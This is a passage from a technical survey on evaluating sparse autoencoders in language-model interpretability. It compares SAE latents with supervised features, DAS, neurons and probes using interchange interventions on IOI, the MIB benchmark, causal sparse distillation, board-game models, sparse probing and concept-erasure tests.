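$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{(f_i w_i)^\top(\hat h - b_d)}{\lVert \hat h - b_d\rVert_2^2}$$

where $b_d$ is the decoder's bias. The weights of the active latents add up to 1, so an edit that removes a total weight near 1 has overwritten nearly everything. The magnitude of a supervised edit serves as the comparison.

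In the two-entry example, the vectors for Mary, John and "first" add up to (1.1, −0.5), and their weights are about 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. Three imaginary dictionaries could all make perfect two-latent edits to this activation, but they would remove different amounts:

| What each latent stands for | Weight removed to change Mary to Mike | Weight removed to change the order |
|---|---|---|
| One value of one attribute | 0.75 | 0.07 |
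| An indirect object together with its position, or a subject | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A full combination of all three attributes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The measure makes the mixed dictionaries easy to detect when the attribute has a small weight, as the order does here. It is much less informative for Mary, because the vector for Mary makes up most of the activation. A small, accurate edit is therefore more impressive for a minor attribute than for a dominant one.

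A dictionary covering every combination would need about 93,000 latents, far more than the 1,024 in the ordinary task-trained SAEs. But 432 latents would cover every name in both positions, so the milder kind of mixing could easily have occurred.

Makelov and colleagues also checked isolation by training linear probes for the three attributes and applying them to edited activations. After a supervised edit, the probes usually predicted the new value of the edited attribute and the old values of the other two.

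### Matching latents to labels

The third test is about interpretation. It compares the prompts on which a latent is active with the prompts that have some property, such as Mary being the indirect object. Precision is the fraction of the latent's active prompts that have the property. Recall is the fraction of prompts with the property on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

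Suppose a latent is active on 100 prompts, 80 of which have Mary as the indirect object, and the data contains 160 such prompts. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and the F1 score is 0.62. Makelov and colleagues usually require an F1 score of at least 0.8, which guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.67. A lower threshold could accept latents that carry no information about the order of the names. If half of the prompts have the indirect object first, a latent that is active on every prompt scores 0.67 for that property.

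They also considered properties that combine a name with a position, names of one gender, and groups of names. Many latents were clearly interpretable, even in SAEs trained on general text, and their interpretations matched the heads' known functions. For example, the name movers' outputs had latents for particular indirect objects.

A latent that fits its label well may still be of little use for editing the model's activations. One latent for a name mover's output was active for a group of 23 names, including Emily, Emma and Andrew, with an F1 score of 0.86. Since Emily and Emma both activate it, exchanging this latent could do little to change one into the other. The F1 score also ignores how strongly a latent is active, so a latent that is weakly active for every name and strongly active for Mary would score badly as a Mary latent.

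Labels give a second way to choose which latents to edit. To change Mary to Mike, one removes the active latents with the highest F1 scores for Mary and adds those with the highest scores for Mike. This is a harder test than the greedy search, which can use any latents regardless of what they seem to mean.

The greedy search makes it easier for SAEs to succeed because it uses the source activation that the edit is supposed to reach and can choose different latents for every prompt. The trained masks in the city tests must use one fixed set of latents for all prompts. Success in the greedy search therefore shows that some small exchange works for each prompt, but not that a particular set of latents is the model's "indirect object" feature, which editing by label comes closer to showing.

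### Why the two versions reached different conclusions

The May 2024 preprint found SAEs clearly behind the supervised dictionary, while the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 found some of them competitive with it. The main differences are these:

| | May 2024 preprint | ICLR 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs trained on task prompts | Ordinary | Ordinary, gated and top-k |
| How the SAEs were chosen | By sparsity and how well reconstructions preserved the logit difference | With more attention to how well they edit |
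| Latents exchanged in the main comparison | 2, 4 or 6 | 2 |
| Result for task-trained SAEs | Behind supervised features | Gated and especially top-k SAEs competitive |
| Result for SAEs trained on general text | Far behind | Far behind |

In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues could edit the order and, to a small extent, the indirect object with ordinary task-trained SAEs. These edits took more latents than a supervised edit, and the most successful ones also removed more weight than a supervised edit did. With SAEs trained on general text, they often had to edit 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect, and editing that many could remove nearly the whole reconstruction. These SAEs performed about as well as task-trained SAEs whose directions were random and frozen.

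In a follow-up post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) call the original way of choosing SAEs unfair. For each location in the circuit, they compared 56 candidates, from four sparsity penalties and 14 points during training, and picked the one whose edits came closest to the counterfactual activations. They also improved the training procedure and added gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Gated SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, although their edits removed more weight. The researchers acknowledge that no experiment separated the effects of these changes.

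Choosing an SAE by its edits is a form of supervision because it requires counterfactual prompts for the attribute. The top-k result is more convincing because the post did not tune $k$, the number of latents that a top-k SAE keeps, but set it to 3 to match the three attributes, and used only SAEs from the end of training. Top-k SAEs still beat gated ones, except in edits to the indirect object that used labelled latents. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, likewise found that top-k SAEs could almost match supervised features.

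The number 3 came from knowing the circuit, though. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know how many variables to allow for.

*SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* also reports that edits tended to work better with sparser SAEs, and that sparsity predicted edit quality better than how much of the logit difference the reconstruction preserved. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with higher scores at higher L0. This may be because the IOI paper limited how many latents an edit could change, while Karvonen and colleagues used a mask with no size limit. If an SAE represents Mary with ten latents, an edit to two of them can replace only part of that representation with Mike's, whereas the mask can swap all ten.

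The successful latents for the indirect object were fairly similar in direction to the supervised vectors, but those for the order were not, probably because SAEs split the order into many latents. Gated SAEs made better edits than ordinary SAEs even though their latents were somewhat less similar to the supervised vectors, so comparing directions would have wrongly ranked ordinary SAEs higher.

### What this implies for general-purpose SAEs

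The improved result shows that an SAE can learn usable features for these variables without labels when little else varies in its training data. Makelov and colleagues trained the gated and top-k SAEs for 2,000 epochs on 20,000 prompts from a few templates. In this data, the names and their order account for much of the variation between activations, so training favors a sparse dictionary that represents them.

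A general-purpose SAE has to divide its latents among everything in web text. Makelov and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million activations, with 8,192 latents per location, and only some of these were ever active on the task's prompts. Names may make up too little of the data for each to get its own latent, which would explain why 23 names share one latent.

All the general-text SAEs in this comparison had the ordinary design, so the experiment doesn't show how a gated or top-k SAE trained on general text would have done. Ordinary SAEs did better when trained on task data, which suggests that training data matters independently of design. But the task-trained and general-text SAEs also differed in size and training procedure, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

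### Two further tasks

Makelov and colleagues applied the method to two other tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17", where the second year should be later than the first. They used ordinary SAEs trained on the task to edit the starting year in the outputs of seven attention heads. Exchanging two latents gave the same prediction as swapping in the true counterfactual activations 90% of the time, compared with 38% without any intervention. Ordinary SAEs can work well when the task has a single attribute to edit, though they also have fewer attributes to separate in that case.

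The second task comes closer to testing a general-purpose SAE. A 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories is given a prompt in which a child loves an animal and a sport, and completes "So Tim really loved both". Either the animal or the sport is a sensible next word. Makelov and colleagues score the animal by checking whether the correct one has a higher logit than the five others in the dataset, and score the sport the same way.

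Supervised edits worked well. After an edit to the animal, the model ranked the new animal highest 73% of the time, close to the 77% for swapping in the true activation, and it still ranked the original sport highest 83% of the time. The top-k SAEs, trained on the model's own training data, could not match this with edits to up to eight latents. These SAEs had 32 or 64 active latents per activation, so a limit of eight was proportionally much tighter than two out of three. The SAEs may have failed because they mix animals with sports, or only because they use many latents for each.

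### Automating the supervised dictionary

All of this required years of knowledge about one circuit and a separate SAE for each part of each head. Venhoff and colleagues remove both requirements.

They first search for the connections between heads that carry an attribute. Replacing the signal on each connection in turn would require a separate run of the model for every one, so they estimate all the effects from gradients. Let $e_b$ and $e_s$ be the signal on a connection for the base and for a source that differs in one attribute, and let $g_b$ and $g_s$ be the gradients of the logit difference with respect to that signal. The estimated effect of the replacement is

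$$\Delta D \approx (e_s - e_b)\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(g_b + g_s)$$

They average this over 250 pairs of prompts, keep the connections with the largest effects, and check them by replacing the real signals with their averages. They then use regression on 10,000 prompts to compute the supervised dictionary.

To avoid training an SAE for each head, they use existing SAEs for the residual stream, which contains the sum of all the heads' outputs. They keep the active latents whose directions align with a head's output at least as much as average, then use least squares to find the strengths that best reconstruct that output.

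This saves a lot of computation, but it changes what the test measures. The SAE's encoder provides only a shortlist of latents, and a new fit sets their strengths, so the score depends mostly on the decoder's directions. An SAE could also represent Mary well in the full residual stream but have no latents that fit one head's contribution to it.

On the original task in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionaries scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90% of edits succeeded. Publicly available SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents did worse on both measures, and even 16 exchanges mostly failed to change the subject or the order. Sufficiency is the distance between the logit difference with the reconstruction and the logit difference with average activations, divided by the same distance for the unchanged model. Because it uses absolute values, a reconstruction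 that pushed the logit difference equally far in the wrong direction would also get a perfect score.

Venhoff and colleagues also built an induction task, in which the model has to repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. On GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia 70M, the supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9, and over 80% of their edits succeeded. On Gemma-2-2B, edits with Gemma Scope SAEs succeeded 40% to 50% of the time with 16 exchanges in one group of connections. With only two exchanges, the success rate was about 25% for the SAE with 65,000 latents and about 5% for the one with 16,000. The larger dictionary seems to contain latents closer to individual names. But 16 exchanges could replace much of a head's output, and Venhoff and colleagues don't report the size of their edits.

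Choosing edit locations automatically can also change what an edit does. Makelov and colleagues edited the subject mainly in the S-inhibition heads, where the edit usually had little effect on the prediction. The automatic search selected connections by their effect on the logit difference, and editing the subject there often made the model predict a word like "the" instead of either name. Venhoff and colleagues think the edit weakened the signal to avoid the subject instead of replacing one subject with another. A large effect on the logit difference therefore doesn't prove that a location is suitable for testing an attribute.

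## Locating task variables across several models and tasks

The tests on names like Mary and John mostly used one small model and a circuit that researchers had already traced. The causal variable track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, covers five tasks and four language models. It tests neurons, SAE latents and supervised subspaces with the same swaps.

A submission consists of a function that maps an activation to features, an inverse that maps them back, and a list of the features that supposedly carry the variable. It can also include a rule for choosing the token. The benchmark performs interchange interventions on those features and counts how often the model's output matches the causal model's. It leaves out prompts where the model gets the base or the source wrong.

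| Task | Variables | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | Position of the correct option, answer letter | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B |
| ARC (Easy), school science questions | Position of the correct option, answer letter | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Two-digit addition | Whether the ones digits carry a one | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Cities from RAVEL | Country, continent, language | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
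| Sentences like the one about Mary and John | Name and position of the subject | GPT-2 Small |

### A causal model of a multiple-choice question

One prompt states that salmon meat is pink, asks what colour it is, and offers A for gray, B for black, C for white and D for pink. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that the model first works out where the correct option is and then looks up its letter:

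$$X_{\text{order}} = \text{position of the correct option in } T, \qquad O_{\text{answer}} = \text{letter at position } X_{\text{order}} \text{ in } T$$

Here $T$ is the prompt. For the salmon question, $X_{\text{order}}$ is 4 and $O_{\text{answer}}$ is D. Suppose the source has the same question but with the options E for gray, Z for black, F for pink and L for white, so the correct option is in position 3. Copying the position into the base should make the model answer C, the base's third letter. Copying the answer letter should make it answer F.

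The benchmark averages over three kinds of source, and the other two are less informative:

| Options in the source | After swapping the position | After swapping the answer letter |
|---|---|---|
| A gray, B black, C pink, D white | C | C |
| E gray, Z black, F white, L pink | D | L |
| E gray, Z black, F pink, L white | C | F |

Sources of the first kind can't distinguish the two variables. With the second kind, a successful swap of the position leaves the answer at D, as would a swap with no effect. A swap that does nothing therefore scores 33% for the position, and so does a swap that always copies the source's answer.

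### The results

Mueller and colleagues trained DAS on the interventions and trained masks to select neurons, principal components or SAE latents. At every layer, they tried a few token positions and kept the best one. The table shows accuracies in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. Each cell lists Gemma-2-2B first and Llama-3.1-8B second.

| Method | Option position, colours | Option position, science | City's country | City's continent |
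|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) / 77 (91) | 76 (88) / 74 (84) | 57 (67) / 58 (64) | 75 (85) / 75 (83) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) / 66 (73) | 63 (80) / 69 (82) | 53 (65) / 53 (59) | 66 (71) / 68 (80) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) / 53 (74) | 64 (81) / 72 (83) | 47 (53) / 48 (54) | 63 (70) / 62 (74) |
| SAE latents | 51 (65) / 58 (65) | 54 (70) / 55 (67) | 49 (56) / 50 (57) | 64 (72) / 64 (72) |
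| Full vector | 44 (77) / 46 (68) | 43 (74) / 47 (72) | 49 (57) / 47 (53) | 48 (62) / 53 (62) |

The claim that SAE latents are no better than neurons is well supported within this benchmark, which has results for both on 16 combinations of model and variable. Averaged over layers, latents score lower than neurons in all 16, by about 7 points on average. At the best layer, they score higher in three, by one point each time. DAS has the highest layer average in every combination except the carry variable in Gemma-2-2B, where no method did better than chance.

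In Mueller and colleagues' city results, latents have a slightly higher layer average than principal components for all three attributes in both models. These results don't support their claim that latents are the worst method apart from swapping the full vector, with an exception for principal components on the colour questions.

The gap between latents and neurons is about 10 points on the multiple-choice tasks but less than 3 on the cities. Half of the city prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should leave unchanged, so an intervention with no effect scores at least 50%. For the country, latents average 49% and 50% and neurons 53%, so neither separates the country at a typical layer, and the small gap is not evidence that SAEs work well.

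### Why the latents did so badly

On the multiple-choice tasks, latents score lower at their best layer than the full vector does at its best layer. This is odd, because a mask can select every latent, which should come close to swapping the full vector. The gap may be partly because Mueller and colleagues add the base's reconstruction error back after each swap, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct keeps its old value.

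The answer letter is useful for checking this because it doesn't have to be separated from anything else at the last layer. Swapping the full vector at that layer's last token is guaranteed to change the answer, and the best full-vector score is 100% on both tasks in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The best score for latents is 90% on the colour questions and 89% on the science questions in Gemma-2-2B, and 99% and 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Latents that mix the answer with something else can't explain these lower scores. Either the reconstruction error contains some of the answer, or the mask left out some of the latents required to change it.

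Too little training of the mask may also have contributed to the gap, but it can't be the main reason, because the gap is just as large on the science questions, where the mask had several hundred updates. On the colour questions, Mueller and colleagues trained the mask for eight passes over about 300 examples in batches of 64, or about 40 updates. Many mask entries would have received even fewer useful updates, because most latents are inactive on most prompts.

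The SAEs came from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Mueller and colleagues had none for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and they report no SAE result for GPT-2 Small. The main finding therefore covers only two language models and two families of SAE released in 2024, in tests where a mask could select any number of latents or neurons. It doesn't cover newer dictionaries such as BeFOND.

### When the variable itself is in doubt

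If the source is badly chosen, a feature that holds the tens digit of the answer can look like one that holds the carry. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 21 + 60 = 81. The ones digits carry in the base but not in the source, so swapping the carry should change the answer to 81. Swapping the tens digit would also produce 81. Using 42 + 29 = 71 as the source distinguishes the two variables. Its ones digits carry, as they do in the base, so swapping the carry should leave the answer at 91, while swapping the tens digit would change it to 71.

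In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS appeared to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers when the sources differed only in the carry, but it failed completely there with random sources. Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS had probably found the tens digit. Averaged over both kinds of source, DAS reached 65% at its best layer, neurons 58% and SAE latents 55%. The 55% isn't evidence against the SAE, because the model may have no carry variable or may store it non-linearly.

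GPT-2 Small's result is also hard to interpret because the errors are large relative to the effect being tested. The causal model for this task predicts a logit difference, so the score is a mean squared error and lower is better. For the subject's name, DAS scored 2.08, neurons 2.35 and the full vector 2.82. An error of 2.08 corresponds to being wrong by about 1.4 logits on a typical prompt, while inverting the name signal should change the logit difference by only about 1.5. Some of this error would remain with any feature, because the causal model predicts the same value for every sentence of a given type.

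### Later submissions

One team entered this track of the 2025 competition based on MIB. Arad and colleagues report that the team added non-linear functions to DAS and didn't submit a new SAE. On Llama-3.1-8B, each of its two methods averaged 70% on the variable for a city's country, compared with 58% for ordinary DAS and 50% for SAE latents.

Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible map might itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. The simpler of the two methods, which adds only a tanh function, scored 53% on the carry variable, no better than DAS at 54%. So it can't learn just any variable, which makes its city results slightly more credible. Still, ordinary DAS is the fairer skyline for an SAE, because an SAE's decoder is also linear.

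### Causal sparse distillation

A low score for latents can mean either that the dictionary lacks the variable or that it spreads the variable over many latents. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, introduces causal sparse distillation to measure this. The method starts from a DAS subspace that already works, called the teacher. It then searches a fixed, pretrained SAE for a small set of latents that, when swapped, approximate the teacher's effect. The result is the share of the teacher's effect that these latents retain.

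Suppose DAS finds a direction along which the country coordinate is 1 for the base and −1 for the source. In one dictionary, a single latent points almost exactly that way, so swapping it moves the coordinate nearly all the way to −1. In another, the direction is an equal mixture of 100 perpendicular latents, so each contributes 1% of the change. Swapping ten of them moves the coordinate only from 1 to 0.8, and flipping its sign takes more than 50. The country is present in both dictionaries, but only the first has a latent that a person could call "the country".

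The method needs a control, because a small set of latents might succeed for reasons unrelated to which latents it contains. The paper therefore compares the selected latents with equally many random ones. The possible outcomes are:

| DAS subspace | Selected latents | Random latents | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | – | – | No linear variable found here, so there is nothing to distil |
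| Works | Work | Fail | A few latents carry the variable |
| Works | Work | Work | The selection is uninformative |
| Works | Fail | Fail | The variable is present, but not in a few latents |

The last outcome has two possible explanations. If the share rises steadily as the method is allowed more latents, the SAE has spread the variable across many latents. If the share stays low even with a large number of latents, the SAE probably doesn't represent the variable well.

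To calibrate the method, the researchers built 16 synthetic settings in which they knew the correct latents. Some settings included distractors, latents that correlate with the correct ones. A version of the method with an L1 penalty picked out exactly the correct latents despite the distractors (F1 score of 1.00), while a trained mask and a mean-difference rule both failed. MIB also selects latents with a trained mask, so some of the SAEs' deficit there could come from the selection, though nobody has shown that the mask makes the same mistakes on real models.

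On real models, the results differ by task. On multiple-choice questions, the selected latents beat random ones at some sites. On RAVEL, random latents often did as well as selected ones, which might be due to how the task is scored. In MIB, making no intervention scores about 50% for the country variable in Gemma-2-2B, and DAS averages 57%. Dividing the first accuracy by the second would give no intervention a recovery score of 88%. A recovery score should subtract the no-intervention accuracy from both the method's accuracy and DAS's accuracy before dividing.

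At sites in a model with 27 billion parameters, DAS worked but a small set of latents could not reproduce its effect. Model size poorly predicts where this happens. The companion paper, *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, predicts the share of the DAS effect that survives distillation from two properties of the decoder that researchers can compute beforehand. These are how closely the best-aligned latents line up with the DAS subspace and the decoder's stable rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses.

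Across Gemma and Qwen models, these two numbers predicted held-out cases with an $R^2$ of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the researchers held out an entire model at a time, $R^2$ was still 0.80. Model size alone gave an $R^2$ of −2.00, meaning three times the squared error of guessing the average. A researcher can therefore check with little compute whether a dictionary is likely to contain a compact version of a DAS subspace. They still need random controls, because the predicted quantity can be high for random latents too.

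### Sparse circuits in the neuron basis

Neurons' strong performance in MIB is surprising because SAEs are usually expected to beat them easily. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Researchers had typically used the entries of an MLP layer's output, after the layer projects its hidden vector down to the size of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the entries of the hidden vector before this projection.

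They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, where "The parents" should continue with "are" and "The parent" with "is". To rank neurons, they multiplied each neuron's change in activation between two such prompts by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the logit difference between the two verbs. They then kept the top-ranked neurons as the circuit and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If the circuit is good, the logit difference should survive this replacement but disappear when only the circuit's neurons are replaced.

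Using the entries before the projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits until Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. Their preferred method, RelP, treats the model's non-linear operations as fixed multipliers when computing gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and neurons matched SAEs trained on the MLP outputs.

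Arora and colleagues think this works because the layer applies a non-linear function to each entry of the hidden vector separately, which makes features more likely to align with individual entries. Most of MIB's neurons are entries of the residual stream, which has no such function, so the new result doesn't directly explain why those neurons did well. It suggests that MIB's baseline could be even stronger, at least in tests that allow neurons from several layers.

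A small circuit also doesn't necessarily isolate a variable, because 200 neurons could control the verb and still carry other information. Arora and colleagues come closer to testing isolation in a second experiment, which uses prompts that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and steering these groups changed the model's answer.

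### Sorting inputs by whether the causal model fits

An accuracy of 65% could mean that a feature works moderately well everywhere, or perfectly on some inputs and not at all on others. Li and colleagues distinguish these cases with a graph. Each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if swapping the feature between them gives the predicted output in both directions. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

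In the logic task, where the answer is ($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$, the feature that scored 78% as "the final answer" split the inputs into two clean groups. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them. "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was always false in one group and always true in the other. A feature that carried only $o_3$ would behave this way, because its swaps would fail only when the source's $o_3$ is false and the two inputs differ on "$o_1$ and $o_2$". With each $o$ true half the time, that happens for 1/2 × 3/8, or 19%, of pairs, so such a feature would score 81%.

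Li and colleagues identified the missing variable from the boundary between the groups. They added this variable, "$o_1$ and $o_2$", to the causal model, searched for it with DAS, and found a nearly perfect match at a later token. They also found a partial match at an earlier token, and they identified $o_1$ by sorting the inputs again for that match. Starting with only the final answer, they recovered the network's intermediate steps.

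However, high accuracy within a group can be trivial. Whenever "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true, the final answer is also true, so swaps within that group should never change the answer. Researchers should check that the variable takes different values inside a group before concluding that the feature works there.

Sorting inputs could make tests of SAEs fairer by limiting them to inputs where the causal model describes the network. But if researchers choose inputs on which DAS succeeds, DAS will have an advantage over the SAE. They can reduce this advantage by using the classifier to choose new inputs, then testing DAS, neurons and latents on those.

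## Dictionary features against probes in detection, removal and steering

Swapping tests need a causal model that predicts the answer after each swap. For many concepts, such as a reviewer's sentiment or a person's profession, researchers have only labelled examples. They can still compare the dictionary with a simple supervised method on detecting the concept, removing it, or steering the model towards it. Detection tests whether latents correlate with the concept, removal tests whether a few latents carry all of it and little else, and steering tests whether a latent can change the output.

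SAE latents detect concepts better than single neurons do, but worse than ordinary probes. With some methods, they also remove concepts more precisely than single neurons do. They are better than probes for steering, but worse than prompting and finetuning.

### Board games with a known state

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models whose only input is lists of moves, one for chess and one for Othello. Linear probes can recover the positions of the pieces from both models' activations, and the rules of each game determine the correct labels exactly. Chess has 768 properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3" (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and Othello has 128.

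The researchers trained over 500 SAEs on each model and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they found the single latent that best predicts each property, as measured by the F1 score, and averaged these scores over all properties. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. They then predicted that property whenever any of its latents was active, and computed the F1 score of the predicted boards in 1,000 new games. These are the best scores:

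| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

A dictionary can have low coverage but good reconstruction. Suppose ten latents each respond to a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and to nothing else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the best F1 score for this property is 0.18, but together the ten latents identify the knight every time. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces would behave like this. The dictionaries therefore represent most of the board, but usually not with one latent per piece and square.

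The probes were trained with labels for every property, so their scores serve as an approximate upper bound. The SAEs had no labels but still found some concepts, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Neither score shows that the model uses these latents to choose its moves.

### Sparse probing with one latent

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues limit how many latents a detector can use. They test 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession from a biography or a programming language from code. For each task, they average each latent over the tokens of a text, select the $k$ latents whose means differ most between the yes and no examples, and train a logistic regression on those. They train on 4,000 examples and test on 1,000.

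Every SAE did significantly better than the same procedure applied to the entries of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which scored 0.65 at layer 12. In MIB, by contrast, latents were no better than neurons. The main reason for the difference is probably the limit on the number of units. MIB's mask could select any number of neurons, and a large set of neurons can represent almost any direction. Sparse probing allows only one, two or five units, which favors SAEs because they concentrate a concept in fewer units.

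Single neurons are a weak baseline, however. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) combines raw dimensions of Gemma 3-4B's activations into groups without training a dictionary. A set of 16,000 such groups matched a trained SAE at sparse probing. A larger set of about 423,000 trailed by 0.01 to 0.02 when the probe could use 5 to 20 groups. So grouping neurons well provides some of the sparse-probing benefit attributed to SAE training.

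### SAE probes against ordinary probes

A practitioner who wants to detect a concept has no reason to use only one neuron, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with the best ordinary classifiers they could train on the full activation. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, on subjects ranging from front-page headlines to logical entailment, and used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text.

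Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between positive and negative examples. The baselines were logistic regression on the neurons, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The metric was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

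Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's toolkit of methods improves test results. They imagined a researcher who picks the best method on validation data and then uses it on test data, because trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test result would let some win by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC would fall slightly. Those probes had looked better on the validation data than they really were.

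They expected SAEs to help more when data was poor, because a classifier that starts from meaningful units has less to learn:

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
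| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

In a test by Kantamneni and colleagues, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase at all. This failure under distribution shift shows that the latent represents something narrower than "mentions of living rooms", even though that description fits the English data. A swap between English prompts would not have revealed this.

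Earlier work at Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of advantage depends largely on which baselines the SAE probes are compared with. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still read only one token. When the researchers added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%.

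SAEs had one interesting success on CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but its activations often didn't match the labels. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. On the sentences judged mislabelled, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. A probe trained on wrong labels can learn the errors, whereas the labels don't affect when a latent activates. But the two were about equally accurate across all sentences, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression had also flagged many of the same errors.

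These results concern usefulness more than isolation. An ordinary probe can predict better by combining traces of many related concepts, which a clean feature shouldn't do. Still, the SAE probes could use up to 128 latents, chosen using labels, so their worse performance suggests that the dictionaries had lost or fragmented some of the information.

### Removing a concept by deleting latents

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced two tests that set latents to zero. The first is spurious correlation removal:

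1. Train a probe to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The probe learns to rely on gender as well as profession.
2. Use a second probe, trained on gender, to find the latents that contribute most to it.
3. Set those latents to zero and test the first probe on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions.

If the deleted latents carried gender and nothing else, the first probe has to rely on profession, and its accuracy rises. The score is the share of the possible improvement:

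$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{skyline}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the first probe's accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{deleted}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{skyline}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession.

A two-class example shows why deletion is a stricter test of completeness than swapping. Suppose an activation has a profession coordinate of +1 for professors and −1 for nurses, and a gender coordinate of +2 for men and −2 for women. A probe trained on the biased data could weight profession by 1 and gender by 2, and predict "professor" if the weighted sum is positive. Gender then contributes ±4 and profession only ±1, so the probe classifies male professors and female nurses correctly and everyone else incorrectly. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, and the skyline is 100%.

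For a male nurse, three possible dictionaries would give these results:

| How the dictionary represents gender | Latents deleted | Coordinates left (profession, gender) | Probe's total | Balanced accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for men, one for women | Both | (−1, 0) | −1, "nurse" | 100% | 1 |
| Two latents for each, with strengths 1.2 and 0.8 | The stronger of each pair | (−1, 0.8) | 0.6, "professor" | 50% | 0 |
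| One latent for each mix of gender and profession | All four | (0, 0) | 0, undecided | 50% | 0 |

The second dictionary would pass a swap test with the same two latents. Replacing their values with those from a woman's biography turns off the latent for men, which adds 1.2 to the gender coordinate, and turns on the latent for women, which subtracts 1.2. The coordinate becomes 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so its sign flips even though the 0.8 that the researcher missed is still there. A swap can therefore succeed by outweighing information that the probe could still read after deletion. The third dictionary fails because its latents don't isolate gender, so deleting them also removes the profession.

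Spurious correlation removal needs data with two labels per text. Targeted probe perturbation works with any set of classes. Researchers train one probe per class, delete the latents that contribute most to class $i$, and measure the new accuracy $A_{i,j}$ of the probe for each class $j$. With $A_j$ for the original accuracy, and written so that higher is better, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\big(A_j - A_{i,j}\big) - \underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\big(A_j - A_{i,j}\big)$$

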